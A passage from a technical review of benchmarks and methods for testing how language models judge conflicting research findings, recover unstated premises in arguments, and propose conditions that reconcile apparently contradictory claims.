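The models scored much lower on substantive conflicts. They matched the reference answer in only 4.10 to 33.85 per cent of cases, even when the researchers told them that the conflict was substantive and that they had to choose the better-supported conclusion. These instructions raised the share of answers that chose a conclusion and gave a reason for it from 6.3 to 17.1 per cent, but agreement with the reference rose by less than one percentage point. The answers also became less consistent, because some models chose a conclusion and then withdrew it when they listed the limitations.

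An automated diagnosis of 5,376 failed answers found that 69.16 per cent named no preferred conclusion and only 1.49 per cent misread the evidence. Most of the failures were therefore hedging, in which the models understood the studies but listed them without saying which deserved more weight. The two strongest models hedged less, with GPT-6.1 Terra naming no preferred conclusion in 39.78 per cent of its failures and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 31.59 per cent. Gemini's most common failure, at 41.86 per cent, was to choose a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not chosen.

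Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fill in a table of each study's species, cells, doses, timing and findings before it answered. Its average agreement with the reference answers was 64.94 per cent, slightly below the 66.35 per cent it reached with the same general rules and no table. The experiment scored the model's answers, not how it labelled conflicts, so a table might still help a model recognise an apparent conflict.

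### Are the reviewers' answers a fair standard?

The low scores on substantive conflicts count against the models only if the reference answers are right and the evidence justifies choosing one conclusion. Zhang and colleagues say they kept only questions where one conclusion was clearly better supported. In one of these questions, preliminary evidence conflicts with a randomised trial, and models often mentioned the trial only as a limitation. It is fair to mark an assistant down for this, because one that won't prefer a randomised trial to preliminary evidence is not much use.

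Other questions are less clear, such as whether people with two copies of a variant of the MTHFR gene have a higher risk of colorectal cancer. The reference answer is that they do. Gemini 3.6 Flash relied on a meta-analysis and a review among the abstracts, concluded that the risk is lower, and received a fail. A meta-analysis would normally outweigh a single study, but the software that proposed the reference answers gave original studies a slightly higher starting weight (0.65) than reviews (0.62). The reviewers could reject its proposals, but accepting an answer on the screen is easier than reaching it independently, so their agreement doesn't show that two experts who read only the abstracts would choose the same side.

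The judge is also instructed to fail any answer that declines to choose, "even if scientifically defensible". When it compares an answer with the reference, it ignores differences in population, tissue, dose and time, so it gives no credit for correctly limiting a conclusion to one group of patients. An assistant trained on this score would learn to choose an answer, but not to state the scope of its conclusion.

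Gemini's score of 33.85 per cent is best read as its agreement with one set of reviewed answers, and its actual accuracy might be higher. The finding about hedging is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on which side the reviewers preferred. The wording of the instructions and the grading explain little of the problem. The original instructions banned "quality rankings", which might have discouraged models from comparing studies, but explicitly allowing them to compare study designs raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's agreement only from 6 to 9 questions out of 100. Gemini 3.6 Flash regraded 144 answers on substantive conflicts and passed 24 per cent for agreement with the reference, while DeepSeek had passed 15 per cent. Both judges passed at least 85 per cent of the answers on every other label.

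### Collections of conflicting claims

Earlier researchers collected contradictory findings without recording the conditions that might explain them. Alamri and Stevenson (2016) introduced one such collection, now known as ManConCorpus, in *A corpus of potentially contradictory research claims from cardiovascular research abstracts*. It contains 259 abstracts from 24 systematic reviews. For each review, an annotator wrote a yes-or-no question, such as whether eating fatty fish reduces older people's risk of heart failure. Two annotators then marked whether each abstract's main claim answered the question yes or no.

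One study in the fish group found no major role for fish in preventing heart failure. Another found a lower risk among older adults who ate tuna or other baked or broiled fish, but not among those who ate fried fish. The corpus labels the first study "no" and the second "yes", and leaves out the cooking method, which might explain the difference. Alamri and Stevenson recognised that context could remove such contradictions, but ignored it to keep the task manageable.

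Later work restored the conditions. In *Conditional Natural Language Inference*, Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2023) had models extract the conditions from pairs of seemingly contradictory sentences, again about biomedicine. BioConflict (Kirubakaran and Gagnier, 2026) covers more of the process. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has models detect contradictions in 250 pairs of papers, extract the contextual variables and write a consensus.

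Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger set of 11,865 pairs of claims in *BioDivergence*. Their opening example concerns the cutoff that laboratories use to decide whether the antibiotic colistin will work against the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*. One claim is that a cutoff of 2 milligrams per litre correctly identifies susceptible bacteria in Greek intensive care units. The other is that the same cutoff misclassifies 30 per cent of resistant bacteria in a Thai surveillance study. Hossain and colleagues want a model to explain the difference by geography, the mix of strains and the laboratory method.

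Geography is a plausible explanation, but it may not be needed. One claim is about susceptible bacteria and the other is about resistant ones, so both could be true in a single hospital, just as a medical test can clear nearly all healthy people and still miss many sick ones. A model that answered "geography" would get credit for a condition that may have nothing to do with the disagreement.

BioDivergence sorts pairs of claims into six types. The counts come from an older version of its test set:

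| Type | Meaning | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The claims are compatible or answer different questions | 1,782 |
| Contextual contradiction | A difference in conditions explains the disagreement | 676 |
| Unresolved scientific controversy | Scientists are still disputing the matter, with evidence on several sides | 24 |
| Underspecified apparent contradiction | The text omits details needed to judge | 11 |
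| Direct contradiction | The claims are incompatible under the same conditions | 7 |
| Evidence insufficiency | The evidence is too weak to judge | 0 |

A contextual contradiction is an apparent conflict, and a direct contradiction is a real one. The test set has only seven direct contradictions, so it can't show how often a model mistakes a real conflict for an apparent one, and a model that treated every disagreement as contextual would score almost as well.

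For each pair, a model also chooses from 13 conditions that might explain the disagreement: population, geography, time period, laboratory protocol, study design, dose or treatment, disease subtype, strain of organism, genetic background, clinical setting, type of sample, definition of the outcome, and an unknown factor. The list has no entry for the level of grouping, so it couldn't describe a reversal like the one Robinson found between states and individuals. A model that Hossain and colleagues trained for the task named the main condition correctly 56.1 per cent of the time on the older test set, only slightly better than the 55.2 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common condition.

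The labels are weak evidence. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced the ones in the test set, and no expert reviewed them. The labelling guidelines also favour contextual over direct contradiction when a case is ambiguous and the text mentions a concrete difference in conditions. Two studies nearly always differ in something, so this rule makes it easy to mislabel a real conflict as an apparent one.

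As a check, Hossain and colleagues had a model from another family, Llama-3.1-8B, relabel 1,000 pairs. It matched 64 per cent of the original labels, with a kappa of only 0.20. This low agreement doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because Llama was given the claims without the abstracts that the original labeller had. But Llama also labelled substantially more pairs as direct contradictions, which fits the suspicion that the original labels miss real conflicts.

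### A fall that memorisation may not explain

Hossain and colleagues made a new version of their test set because the older one shared material with the training set. In the older version, 93.6 per cent of the test pairs had at least one abstract that also appeared in training, so a model could do well by remembering articles. The new version has no article in both sets. The main measure is the F1 score for contextual contradictions,

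F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of pairs a model calls contextual that have that label, and R is the share of pairs with that label that the model finds. The trained model's F1 fell from 0.521 to 0.401.

Hossain and colleagues attribute the fall to memorised articles, but Mistral-7B, which they tested without any training on BioDivergence, fell almost as far, from 0.502 to 0.389. It had no training articles to remember, so the new test pairs are probably harder or include fewer contextual contradictions, which also tends to lower F1. On new articles, a model trained on about 10,000 labelled pairs scored barely higher than one without that training. But the trained model was small and the labels were noisy, so the result is weak evidence of what better training data could achieve.

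### When a model expects one answer

A model may misjudge a conflict because it fails to notice which findings describe the same experiment, or because it reasons badly once it knows. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) separated these steps with an artificial puzzle. Twelve laboratories repeat some of one another's experiments, and the true effect is the same each time. But a copying accident has swapped every increase and decrease in some laboratories' records, and the model has to work out which records are affected.

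Let x be 0 for a laboratory whose records are intact and 1 for one whose records are reversed. If laboratories A and B report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both records are reversed or neither is, so x_A = x_B. If they report opposite directions, x_A ≠ x_B. Suppose A agrees with B, B agrees with C, and A disagrees with C. Then

x_A = x_B, x_B = x_C and x_A ≠ x_C,

which can't all hold, so one report must be wrong. Each full puzzle has 24 such constraints. One solution satisfies 23 of them, a runner-up satisfies 22, and no other satisfies more than 21.

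When Zeevi and colleagues stated the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best solution in 90 per cent of 48 puzzles and Claude Opus 5 in 96 per cent. They then presented the same constraints as 44 short laboratory reports in varied wording, and the models had to work out which reports belonged together. In one version, the second-best solution fitted textbook biology better than the best solution did. Claude found the best solution in 27 per cent of these puzzles and chose the second-best in 34 of the 48. In another version, which removed the biological preference but kept the constraints, Claude's success rate was 79 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 65 to 77 per cent between the two versions, a difference that could be due to chance.

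Claude also did much better after the researchers added one sentence to its instructions, stating that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. It solved 92 per cent of the puzzles that had the misleading biology, up from 44 per cent with instructions that already told it to put the evidence into formal terms. The added sentence didn't identify which reports formed a pair. Claude could evidently do the logic but had trouble seeing which findings to compare.

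In a real dispute, a model with the same weakness might accept the familiar claim and look for a condition that explains away the surprising one. But relying on expectations isn't always a mistake. If a laboratory reports that a drug does the opposite of what it did in a hundred earlier studies, it's reasonable to guess that the laboratory made an error. Zeevi and colleagues don't treat following the constraints more closely as better science. The puzzle shows that expectations can override the evidence a model has been told to use, but not how often this happens with ordinary abstracts.

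### Tests outside biomedicine

No benchmark outside biomedicine appears to have expert-checked labels for apparent and substantive conflicts between research findings. The closest is in economics: *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) gives a model the result of one study and the setting of another, and has it predict the second study's result. In one example, a higher subsidy increased insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and the model has to predict the effect of a subsidy on CommCare, a subsidised insurance exchange.

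In 124 of 415 pairs, the two studies reported different results, and in 50 of those the effect changed direction. Nineteen models predicted an average of 44.27 per cent of these 124 results correctly, compared with 87.74 per cent when the studies agreed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 80.6 per cent of them correctly. When Lee and colleagues withheld the other study's result, average accuracy on these pairs rose to 55.81 per cent, so a true finding from elsewhere had misled the models. People also find the task hard. In a small comparison, three economists got 47.2 per cent of such questions right, and commercial models averaged 36.3 per cent on the same questions.

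These results show that models apply findings to settings where they don't hold. They don't show whether a model can tell an apparent conflict from a real one, because Lee and colleagues supply both settings and count each study's result as correct for its own. If one of two conflicting studies was wrong, the benchmark would still attribute the difference to context.

Other tests use web pages. ConfRAG, the benchmark in *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, has 1,814 questions, 57.2 per cent of which have explicitly contradictory sources. One of its tasks measures how well a model covers the reasons behind the different answers. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, study questions with several valid answers, some of which conflict. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, contradictions on the web often come from misinformation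 or outdated pages, and spotting those is a different skill from finding hidden conditions.

*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) offers a worked example from machine learning rather than a benchmark. It uses a formal language called Lara to record each claim together with the systems compared, the measure and the experimental setting. Two claims about pruning, which shrinks a neural network by removing parts of it, count as opposed only if all of these match, in which case Lara marks both as contested. If the settings differ, both claims stand, but Lara also records an open question and the need for an experiment that tests both systems in a shared setting. Without that experiment, nobody knows whether the setting affected the results.

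## Recovering unstated assumptions with argument mining

After labelling a conflict correctly, an assistant still has to work out what each person took for granted to explain why they disagree. Argument mining is one way to try. It identifies the claims in a text and the premises offered for or against them, then links them in a graph that shows which statements support or attack others. People leave many premises unstated, and these are called implicit premises. An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. Language models readily propose implicit premises, but several usually fit, and the text often doesn't show which one the speaker had in mind.

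### From a text to a graph

In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) build such graphs with a series of prompts to a language model. Suppose a woman says, "My blood pressure was 120 before my run and 170 in the middle of it, so exercise raises blood pressure." Her brother replies, "No, exercise lowers it. My resting blood pressure has dropped by 6 since I took up running."

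The model first picks out the statements that make up the argument, which here are two sets of readings and two conclusions. It rewrites each one to make sense alone, so "it lowers it" becomes "exercise lowers blood pressure". Starting from the main conclusion, it looks for statements that support or attack it, then for statements that support or attack those. Her readings support her conclusion, his support his, and his conclusion attacks hers. For each link, the model proposes an assumption that the speaker left unstated. She seems to assume that a reading taken mid-run shows what exercise does to blood pressure, while he seems to assume that a resting reading after months of training shows it.

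The system also separates rebuttals from undercuts. Someone who rebuts a statement denies it, whereas someone who undercuts an argument accepts the statement but denies that the conclusion follows from it. If someone argues that it rained because the lawn is wet, "the sprinkler ran overnight" is an undercut. So is "but you took that reading in the middle of a run", because the speaker accepts the woman's figure but objects to what she infers from it. People who point out a hidden scope condition are usually undercutting.

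In symbols, let p be her readings, q his, and R the claim that exercise raises blood pressure. Neither set of readings settles R without a further rule:

p, p → R ⊢ R

q, q → ¬R ⊢ ¬R,

where ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows from the left. Both sets of readings are correct, and R can't be both true and false, so at least one of the rules is false. The scope conditions are hidden in these rules, because each rule lets one kind of reading settle a question about exercise in general. Once the brother and sister add their scope conditions to their conclusions, they no longer need the rules. (They do still have to assume that their own readings are typical.)

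Some hidden conditions are not assumptions that anyone made. Someone who compares the overall success rates of the two kidney-stone operations has probably never thought about stone size. Their argument relies on a vaguer premise, that the two groups of patients were alike. Argument mining can recover this premise, which gives an assistant a reason to check how the groups differed, but it can't show that they differed in stone size.

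Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It identified the main conclusion in 92.5 per cent of cases, and two annotators gave its implicit premises an average score of 2.86 out of 3. But the annotators judged whether the premises were adequate, missing or redundant, and an adequate premise need not be the one the speaker relied on. The system's graphs also varied considerably between runs, so a second run may attribute a different assumption to the same speaker.

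The system did worse on abstracts of clinical trials, which are closer to what an assistant would read in a medical dispute. Its F1 score for finding links was 20.8, compared with 39.7 for an earlier system. The score was low largely because the system's statements had to match the annotators' wording exactly. When the researchers supplied the statements, the score rose to 51.5.

### Choosing between two premises

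Early tests of this skill asked models to choose from candidate assumptions. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), which Ivan Habernal and co-authors introduced in 2018, each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are premises that would connect the reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, in which case the reason would support the opposite claim.

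BERT, an early language model, chose the correct warrant for up to 77 per cent of the items, close to the 80 per cent that untrained people averaged. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) showed that BERT was relying on cues in the warrants' wording. It still reached 71 per cent when it saw only the two warrants, without the claim or reason. One cue was the word "not", which marked the correct warrant 61 per cent of the time when it appeared in only one of the two. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that such words no longer helped. BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

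Newer models do much better on the original items. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel et al., 2026) includes this task among its 46 argumentation tasks. Llama-3.3-70B reached an F1 of 0.908 on it after seeing four examples. The model wasn't trained on the task, so it couldn't have picked up the word patterns the way BERT did. However, the items had been public for years and may have been in its general training data.

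An assistant in a real dispute has no list of candidates and must write the premise itself. ArgBench includes four tasks of that kind, but scores them by how similar the output is to a reference text. This measure hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Averaged over all ten generation tasks, scores ranged only from 0.79 to 0.87 across eleven models and three prompting methods. Similarity is also a poor measure for hidden assumptions because opposite assumptions can share most of their words, as the two warrants about Google do.

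### Testing whether the conclusion follows

Another way to check a proposed premise is to add it to the argument and see whether the conclusion then follows. Feng and Hunter automated this check in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (March 2026). In their opening example, someone says that the weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. If r is the forecast and u is the advice, r alone doesn't entail u, but r and the unstated premise r → u together do.

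In their pipeline, the language model DeepSeek v3.2 receives a premise and a claim and writes one, two or three short statements that lead from one to the other. A parser then turns every sentence into a graph of who does what, and a program converts the graph into a logical formula. "The boy does not want to go" becomes

arg0(want, boy) ∧ ¬(arg1(want, go) ∧ arg0(go, boy)),

where arg0 generally marks the subject of a verb and arg1 its object.

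People rarely repeat themselves word for word, so the system has to decide which parts of the formulas mean the same thing. An embedding model, which represents phrases as lists of numbers, gives "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" a similarity score of 0.85. This is above the 0.6 threshold, so the system treats them as one statement. Another model checks for contradictions, such as between walking and sleeping. Finally, a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, tests the premises together with the denial of the claim. If they can't all be true, the claim follows from the premises.

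Feng and Hunter used ARCT and a set of short stories called ANLI. In one story, Jane, a piano teacher, spends a morning drinking coffee and reading. The unstated assumption is that none of her students had a lesson that day. Each setting had 250 cases in which the claim should follow, and the table shows how often the system found that it did.

| Added premises | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
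| One from the dataset | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated | 71.6% | 56.0% |

Longer chains may do better partly because they contain more phrases that the claim can match. That would also explain why a single generated premise does better than the one from the dataset. The dataset's premise, "Comments sections are a welcome distraction from my work", is a sensible link to the claim that comment sections have not failed, but it shares few words with it.

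The system also has to reject bad premises, so DeepSeek also wrote chains that lead away from the claim. In a test with equal numbers of good and bad chains, a program that always answered "it follows" would get an F1 of 0.67 for recognising good chains. With three generated steps, the pipeline's best F1 for good chains was 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT. It was better at recognising bad chains, with F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.72 respectively. These are the best scores from a range of thresholds tried on the same items, so they somewhat overstate its performance. The pipeline's advantage is that a reader can inspect every premise and match it used.

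The translation into logic also loses information that matters for scope. The graphs keep explicit time phrases such as "yesterday" but don't record verb tense, so "exercise lowered my blood pressure" and "exercise will lower my blood pressure" have the same graph.

*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, August 2026) extended the method to texts in which several statements support and attack one another. Feng and Hunter took 420 pairs of statements from a corpus of 112 short texts, with equal numbers of supporting, attacking and unrelated pairs, so guessing would get a third right. The system classified 42.6 per cent correctly without implicit premises, about 51 per cent with one, and 55.5 per cent with a chain of four.

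In this experiment, Feng and Hunter told the language model whether the claim followed from the first statement or contradicted it, and the model then wrote premises to fit. It wrote none for unrelated pairs. This is reasonable for spelling out a link that somebody has already found, but an assistant facing a dispute has to work out whether the two claims conflict. If a developer's instructions suggest that the claims are compatible, a model that writes premises to fit a given answer will probably write some that make them compatible.

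### More than one premise fits

In one of the August examples, the writer argues that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they produce a lot of odour. In the generated chain, odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases that pollute the air and harm people's health. The writer might have meant that, or might have meant only that nobody should have to live with a bad smell. This second assumption completes the argument just as well without involving health.

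Logic can't choose between them. For any added premise X,

p, X ⊢ R exactly when X ⊢ p → R.

The solver therefore accepts any premise at least as strong as the rule "if p, then R", including R itself, even though adding R assumes the conclusion.

Whether a dispute is real can depend on which unstated premise a person holds. Suppose the runner who disagrees with his doctor says only that blood pressure rises during a run, so exercise raises it. He might be counting the temporary rise itself, or he might believe that such rises accumulate. Either premise would complete his argument, but he and his doctor really disagree only if he believes the rises accumulate.

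When a speaker's unstated premise is unclear, readers often choose the one that makes the speaker most reasonable. This is risky for an assistant, because the most charitable reading of two opposed speakers often makes both of them right. If the runner does believe that the rises accumulate, that reading would reconcile two views that conflict. Anything else he has said about his resting pressure would be better evidence of what he believes, as would his answer if the assistant asked him.

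### Comparing two speakers

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI, including guests who had never spoken to each other. Two models worked independently on each step and a third combined their results. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, 76 per cent of which rested on at least one unstated premise. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that guaranteeing the safety of a superintelligent system would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. He left out the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

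Some types of premise went unstated much more often than others:

| Type of premise | Share left unstated |
|---|---|
| Evaluation (what is good or bad) | 42.5% |
| Definition | 39.7% |
| Cause and effect | 32.3% |
| Current or past fact | 9.1% |
| Forecast | 4.9% |

The models supplied the unstated premises on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent, so these shares depend on how readily the models added premises. Scope conditions have no separate type, so a hidden condition in the blood pressure dispute could be classed as a definition (whether "exercise" means a session or a programme) or as a fact about when someone took a reading.

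To compare an optimist with a pessimist, the models first checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair didn't count as a disagreement. 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk conflicted, but only 37 per cent of those on jobs and 26 per cent of those on human relationships. Some of the relationship pairs that didn't conflict may have been about different topics.

For each conflicting pair, the models then looked for the premises that clashed, sorted the clashes by type, and checked whether each clash would dissolve if the speakers settled another one. Koçak and colleagues call a clash that doesn't depend on any other a root divergence. They found seven clashes between Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, another computer scientist, who thinks the risks are manageable. Three were roots, and one of these was whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to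 keep up. The other four clashes, including whether built-in guardrails can be guaranteed to work, depended on it.

Another root of the disagreement looks like a hidden scope condition. LeCun said that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, and Yampolskiy replied that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance. Both could accept that countermeasures work when people survive the first failure and can learn from it, but they would still disagree about whether AI's failures will be like that.

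Across all the pairs on existential risk, 40 per cent of the roots were about causes and 26 per cent were forecasts. Only 19 per cent were about current or past facts, although such facts made up 39 per cent of the premises. If these figures are right, collecting more data about today's AI would settle relatively few of these disagreements.

In 95 of the 8,660 conflicting pairs, the models found no clashing premises. In one of these, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, thinks AI companionship has great potential if developed responsibly, while the programmer George Hotz warns that systems designed to hold people's attention will do harm. Both could be right if they are talking about different kinds of product. An assistant should tell people about this kind of condition, but the method records only that it found no divergence.

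The human checks covered only part of this process. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation, but they compared the chains with model-written summaries, not the transcripts. For the clashes, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another. On existential risk, both independent models had found the clash in 74 per cent of cases. Nobody has tested the root labels by having two speakers settle a root disagreement and checking whether their other disagreements go away.

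*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) tests arguments against ready-made worldviews instead of guessing what a speaker assumed. The system has six, such as libertarian, communist and religious-conservative, each with its own values and definitions. A user enters an argument, for instance for a universal basic income, and the system reports how it fares under up to three of them, which the paper calls conditional validity. The results resemble scope conditions, but the conditions are mostly values, and the factual premises stay the same under every worldview. The system would therefore be of little use to the brother and sister, who presumably both want healthy blood pressure.

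Three philosophy students and 52 other people evaluated TruthSplit. The students gave it 4.67 out of 5 for ease of use, and the larger group gave it 4.07 for how well they understood its account of the disagreements. Stieger and colleagues did not test whether those accounts are correct, leaving that for future work. All the participants described themselves as politically centrist, so the study can't show whether libertarians or communists would recognise their own views in TruthSplit's accounts.

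### When people only seem to agree

An assistant that guesses an assumption wrongly may persuade two people that they agree when they don't. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this happening without an assistant. A technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code, meaning an older version written for the language Lua. The engineer agrees, and nothing they say reveals the misunderstanding, so the engineer spends a week learning PyTorch, the modern library.

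Liu and colleagues therefore have a model read the conversation and write multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers separately. If two people choose different answers, they may have a hidden disagreement. To measure how well models find these disagreements, they generated 300 test conversations with planted disagreements and had another model answer as the participants. Only about a quarter of the planted disagreements were about what a word meant. Others were about scope, procedure or the criteria for a decision. The table gives F1 scores for finding the planted disagreements.

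| Model | Lists disagreements directly | Writes questions | Writes questions, knowing each person's private goals and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | not reported | 51.8 | not reported |

The scores in the last column are high partly because the planted disagreements came from those same goals and assumptions. But they still suggest that the models lacked information more than reasoning ability, because Qwen3-8B, a small model, did far better with the private information than GPT-5.4 did without it. Training made up about half of that difference for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that conversations and job descriptions contain some clues to people's assumptions. The trained model's small lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

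In 18 working meetings with 43 participants, the trained model's questions revealed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4. When participants answered one of its questions differently, they judged the difference to be a genuine hidden disagreement 94.5 per cent of the time. The model still missed nearly half of the 87 distinct disagreements that it and two other models found in total, and all three may have missed others.

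## Proposing a condition that makes both claims true

An assistant that knows what two people assumed still has to think of a condition under which both could be right. Abduction is the philosophers' term for reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, distinguishes generating a hypothesis from choosing among supplied ones. Two systems from 2026 generate reconciliations, one from a pair of sentences and the other from an archive of experiments. Both often produce plausible conditions, but neither determines whether they are true.

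### Two tests for an explanation

In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) give a model two sentences that seem to contradict each other and ask for one sentence that reconciles them. In their opening example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. Both can be true if her daily chore is buying coffee for her co-workers.

They score the explanations with natural language inference, the task of deciding how one text bears on another. A judge model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses a label. It chooses "entailment" if the hypothesis is most likely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is most likely false, and "neutral" otherwise. Let p be the premise, h the hypothesis, e the explanation and J the judge's label. The judge must first label the original pair a contradiction. The explanation then succeeds if

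J(p + e, h) = entailment, and

J(p, e) ≠ contradiction,

where p + e is the premise followed by the explanation.

In the coffee example, p is "Cassie hates coffee" and h is "She buys coffee every day". The explanation that Cassie has a daily coffee run for her co-workers passes the first test because someone who knew both this and p would expect her to buy coffee every day. It passes the second because people who hate coffee can still fetch it for others. "Cassie's co-workers drink coffee" would pass the second test but fail the first, since it gives no reason to think that Cassie buys the coffee. "Cassie now loves coffee and buys a cup every morning" would fail the second test because it contradicts p. An explanation that just repeated h would also fail the second test.

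To pass the first test, an explanation must do more than make the two sentences compatible. Chan and colleagues base the test on the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that an explanation should make what it explains highly likely. If Cassie sometimes did favours for colleagues, both sentences could be true, but nobody would predict from this that she buys coffee every day. This is a sensible standard for scope conditions too. "Results may vary between populations" is compatible with almost any pair of findings and predicts neither, so an assistant that offered it as a reconciliation would only be hedging.

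The tests can also accept several explanations for the same pair. BioDivergence, the biomedical benchmark, asks for reconciliations as well, but Hossain and colleagues score them by their similarity to a machine-written reference answer, which penalises good explanations that differ from it.

### Results for 13 models

The pairs come from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of sentences. "Contradiction" was the most common label for 275 pairs, and the test uses the 195 of these on which the judge agreed. None of the 275 was unanimous, and on average only 62 of the 100 people chose "contradiction". In one pair, the premise is that a man donates a lot of the material but not everything, and the hypothesis is that he donates all of it. The unstated condition is what "all" refers to. Chan and colleagues point out that he might have given all the material he had, but not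 all that the recipient needed.

The researchers chose pairs that people disagreed about and told the models to reconcile every one, so the test has no item where the right response is that the two sentences can't both be true. It therefore measures whether a model can reconcile two sentences when asked, but not whether it would recognise when it shouldn't.

The researchers ran 13 models twice, once answering directly and once reasoning first. For six of these models, the table gives the share of explanations that passed both tests.

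| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.1% | 54.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.1% | 62.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 62.6 per cent. Most models had more trouble with the first test, making the hypothesis likely, than with the second, avoiding a contradiction of the premise. Qwen3.5-4B, answering directly, passed the first 18 per cent of the time and the second 76 per cent. In one pair, the premise is that a group cooked all its food in a single large clay pot, and the hypothesis is that the group used multiple clay pots. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that the group replaced the pot several times as it wore out, so it had one pot at a time but several over the years. Qwen3.5-9B, answering directly, wrote that the single pot was communal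 and that individual pots weren't used for cooking, which is fluent but doesn't resolve the contradiction.

### Longer reasoning and lower success

All 13 models did better when they reasoned first. But among the explanations that models wrote this way, longer outputs succeeded less often. Chan and colleagues estimated that doubling the length of the output was associated with 44 per cent lower odds of success, after controlling for the model and for how many annotators had called the pair contradictory. That is the difference between a 60 per cent chance of success and a chance of about 46 per cent.

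This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes failure, because a model may simply write more when a pair is hard to reconcile, and the annotators' votes measure difficulty only roughly. Some of the extra reasoning seems unnecessary. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B each reached a good idea within about the first 7 per cent of one output, then used thousands of tokens to redraft and recheck it. Both final explanations passed, so the extra work did no harm in those cases. A smaller Gemma model failed because it misstated the hypothesis early in its reasoning and built its explanation on the mistake.

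Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, found a similar pattern when they tested eight language models on 27 datasets: within a dataset, longer written reasoning went with lower accuracy. They also found that telling models to write out their reasoning helped when an explanation had to follow from a chain of evidence, but often hurt when the models had to invent one freely. That seems to conflict with the improvement in all 13 models on the reconciliation task. The difference may lie in how the researchers turned reasoning on, since Salimi and colleagues requested it in the prompt, whereas the 13 models used a built-in reasoning mode. (This is itself only a proposed condition, and the two studies differ in other ways.)

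### Does the judge agree with people?

Gemma-4-31B served as the judge. It matched the annotators' most common label 94 per cent of the time on pairs where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, but only 75 per cent of the time on the whole dataset. It also rarely accepted irrelevant explanations. It passed 6 per cent of the 50 explanations that Chan and colleagues wrote to reuse words from both sentences without reconciling them, and 2 per cent of those that a model wrote for the same purpose. Success rates changed little when GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge instead, and the best was again about 62 per cent.

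Two of the researchers then marked 104 explanations themselves. They agreed with each other on 76 per cent (kappa 0.43). The judge agreed with each of them nearly as well, on 77 per cent for one (kappa 0.39) and 72 per cent for the other (kappa 0.37).

The judge's passes are less reliable than its overall agreement with people suggests. On the 79 explanations where the two people agreed, the judge gave the same verdict 82 per cent of the time, but most of these matches were explanations it correctly rejected. The reported precision (0.571) and recall (0.706) imply that the judge passed 21 of the 79 and that both people accepted only 12 of those 21. The sample is small and includes the weakest models, so the error rate may be lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, people might well accept fewer than 62.6 per cent of its explanations.

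### An explanation can pass without being true

The two tests check whether an explanation would reconcile the sentences if it were true, but not whether it is true. The human markers also judged whether each explanation would be effective "if true". They judged whether it was plausible too, but had no facts to check it against. Cassie might buy coffee for her co-workers, for her husband or for a café that she runs, and a suitably worded version of any of these would pass.

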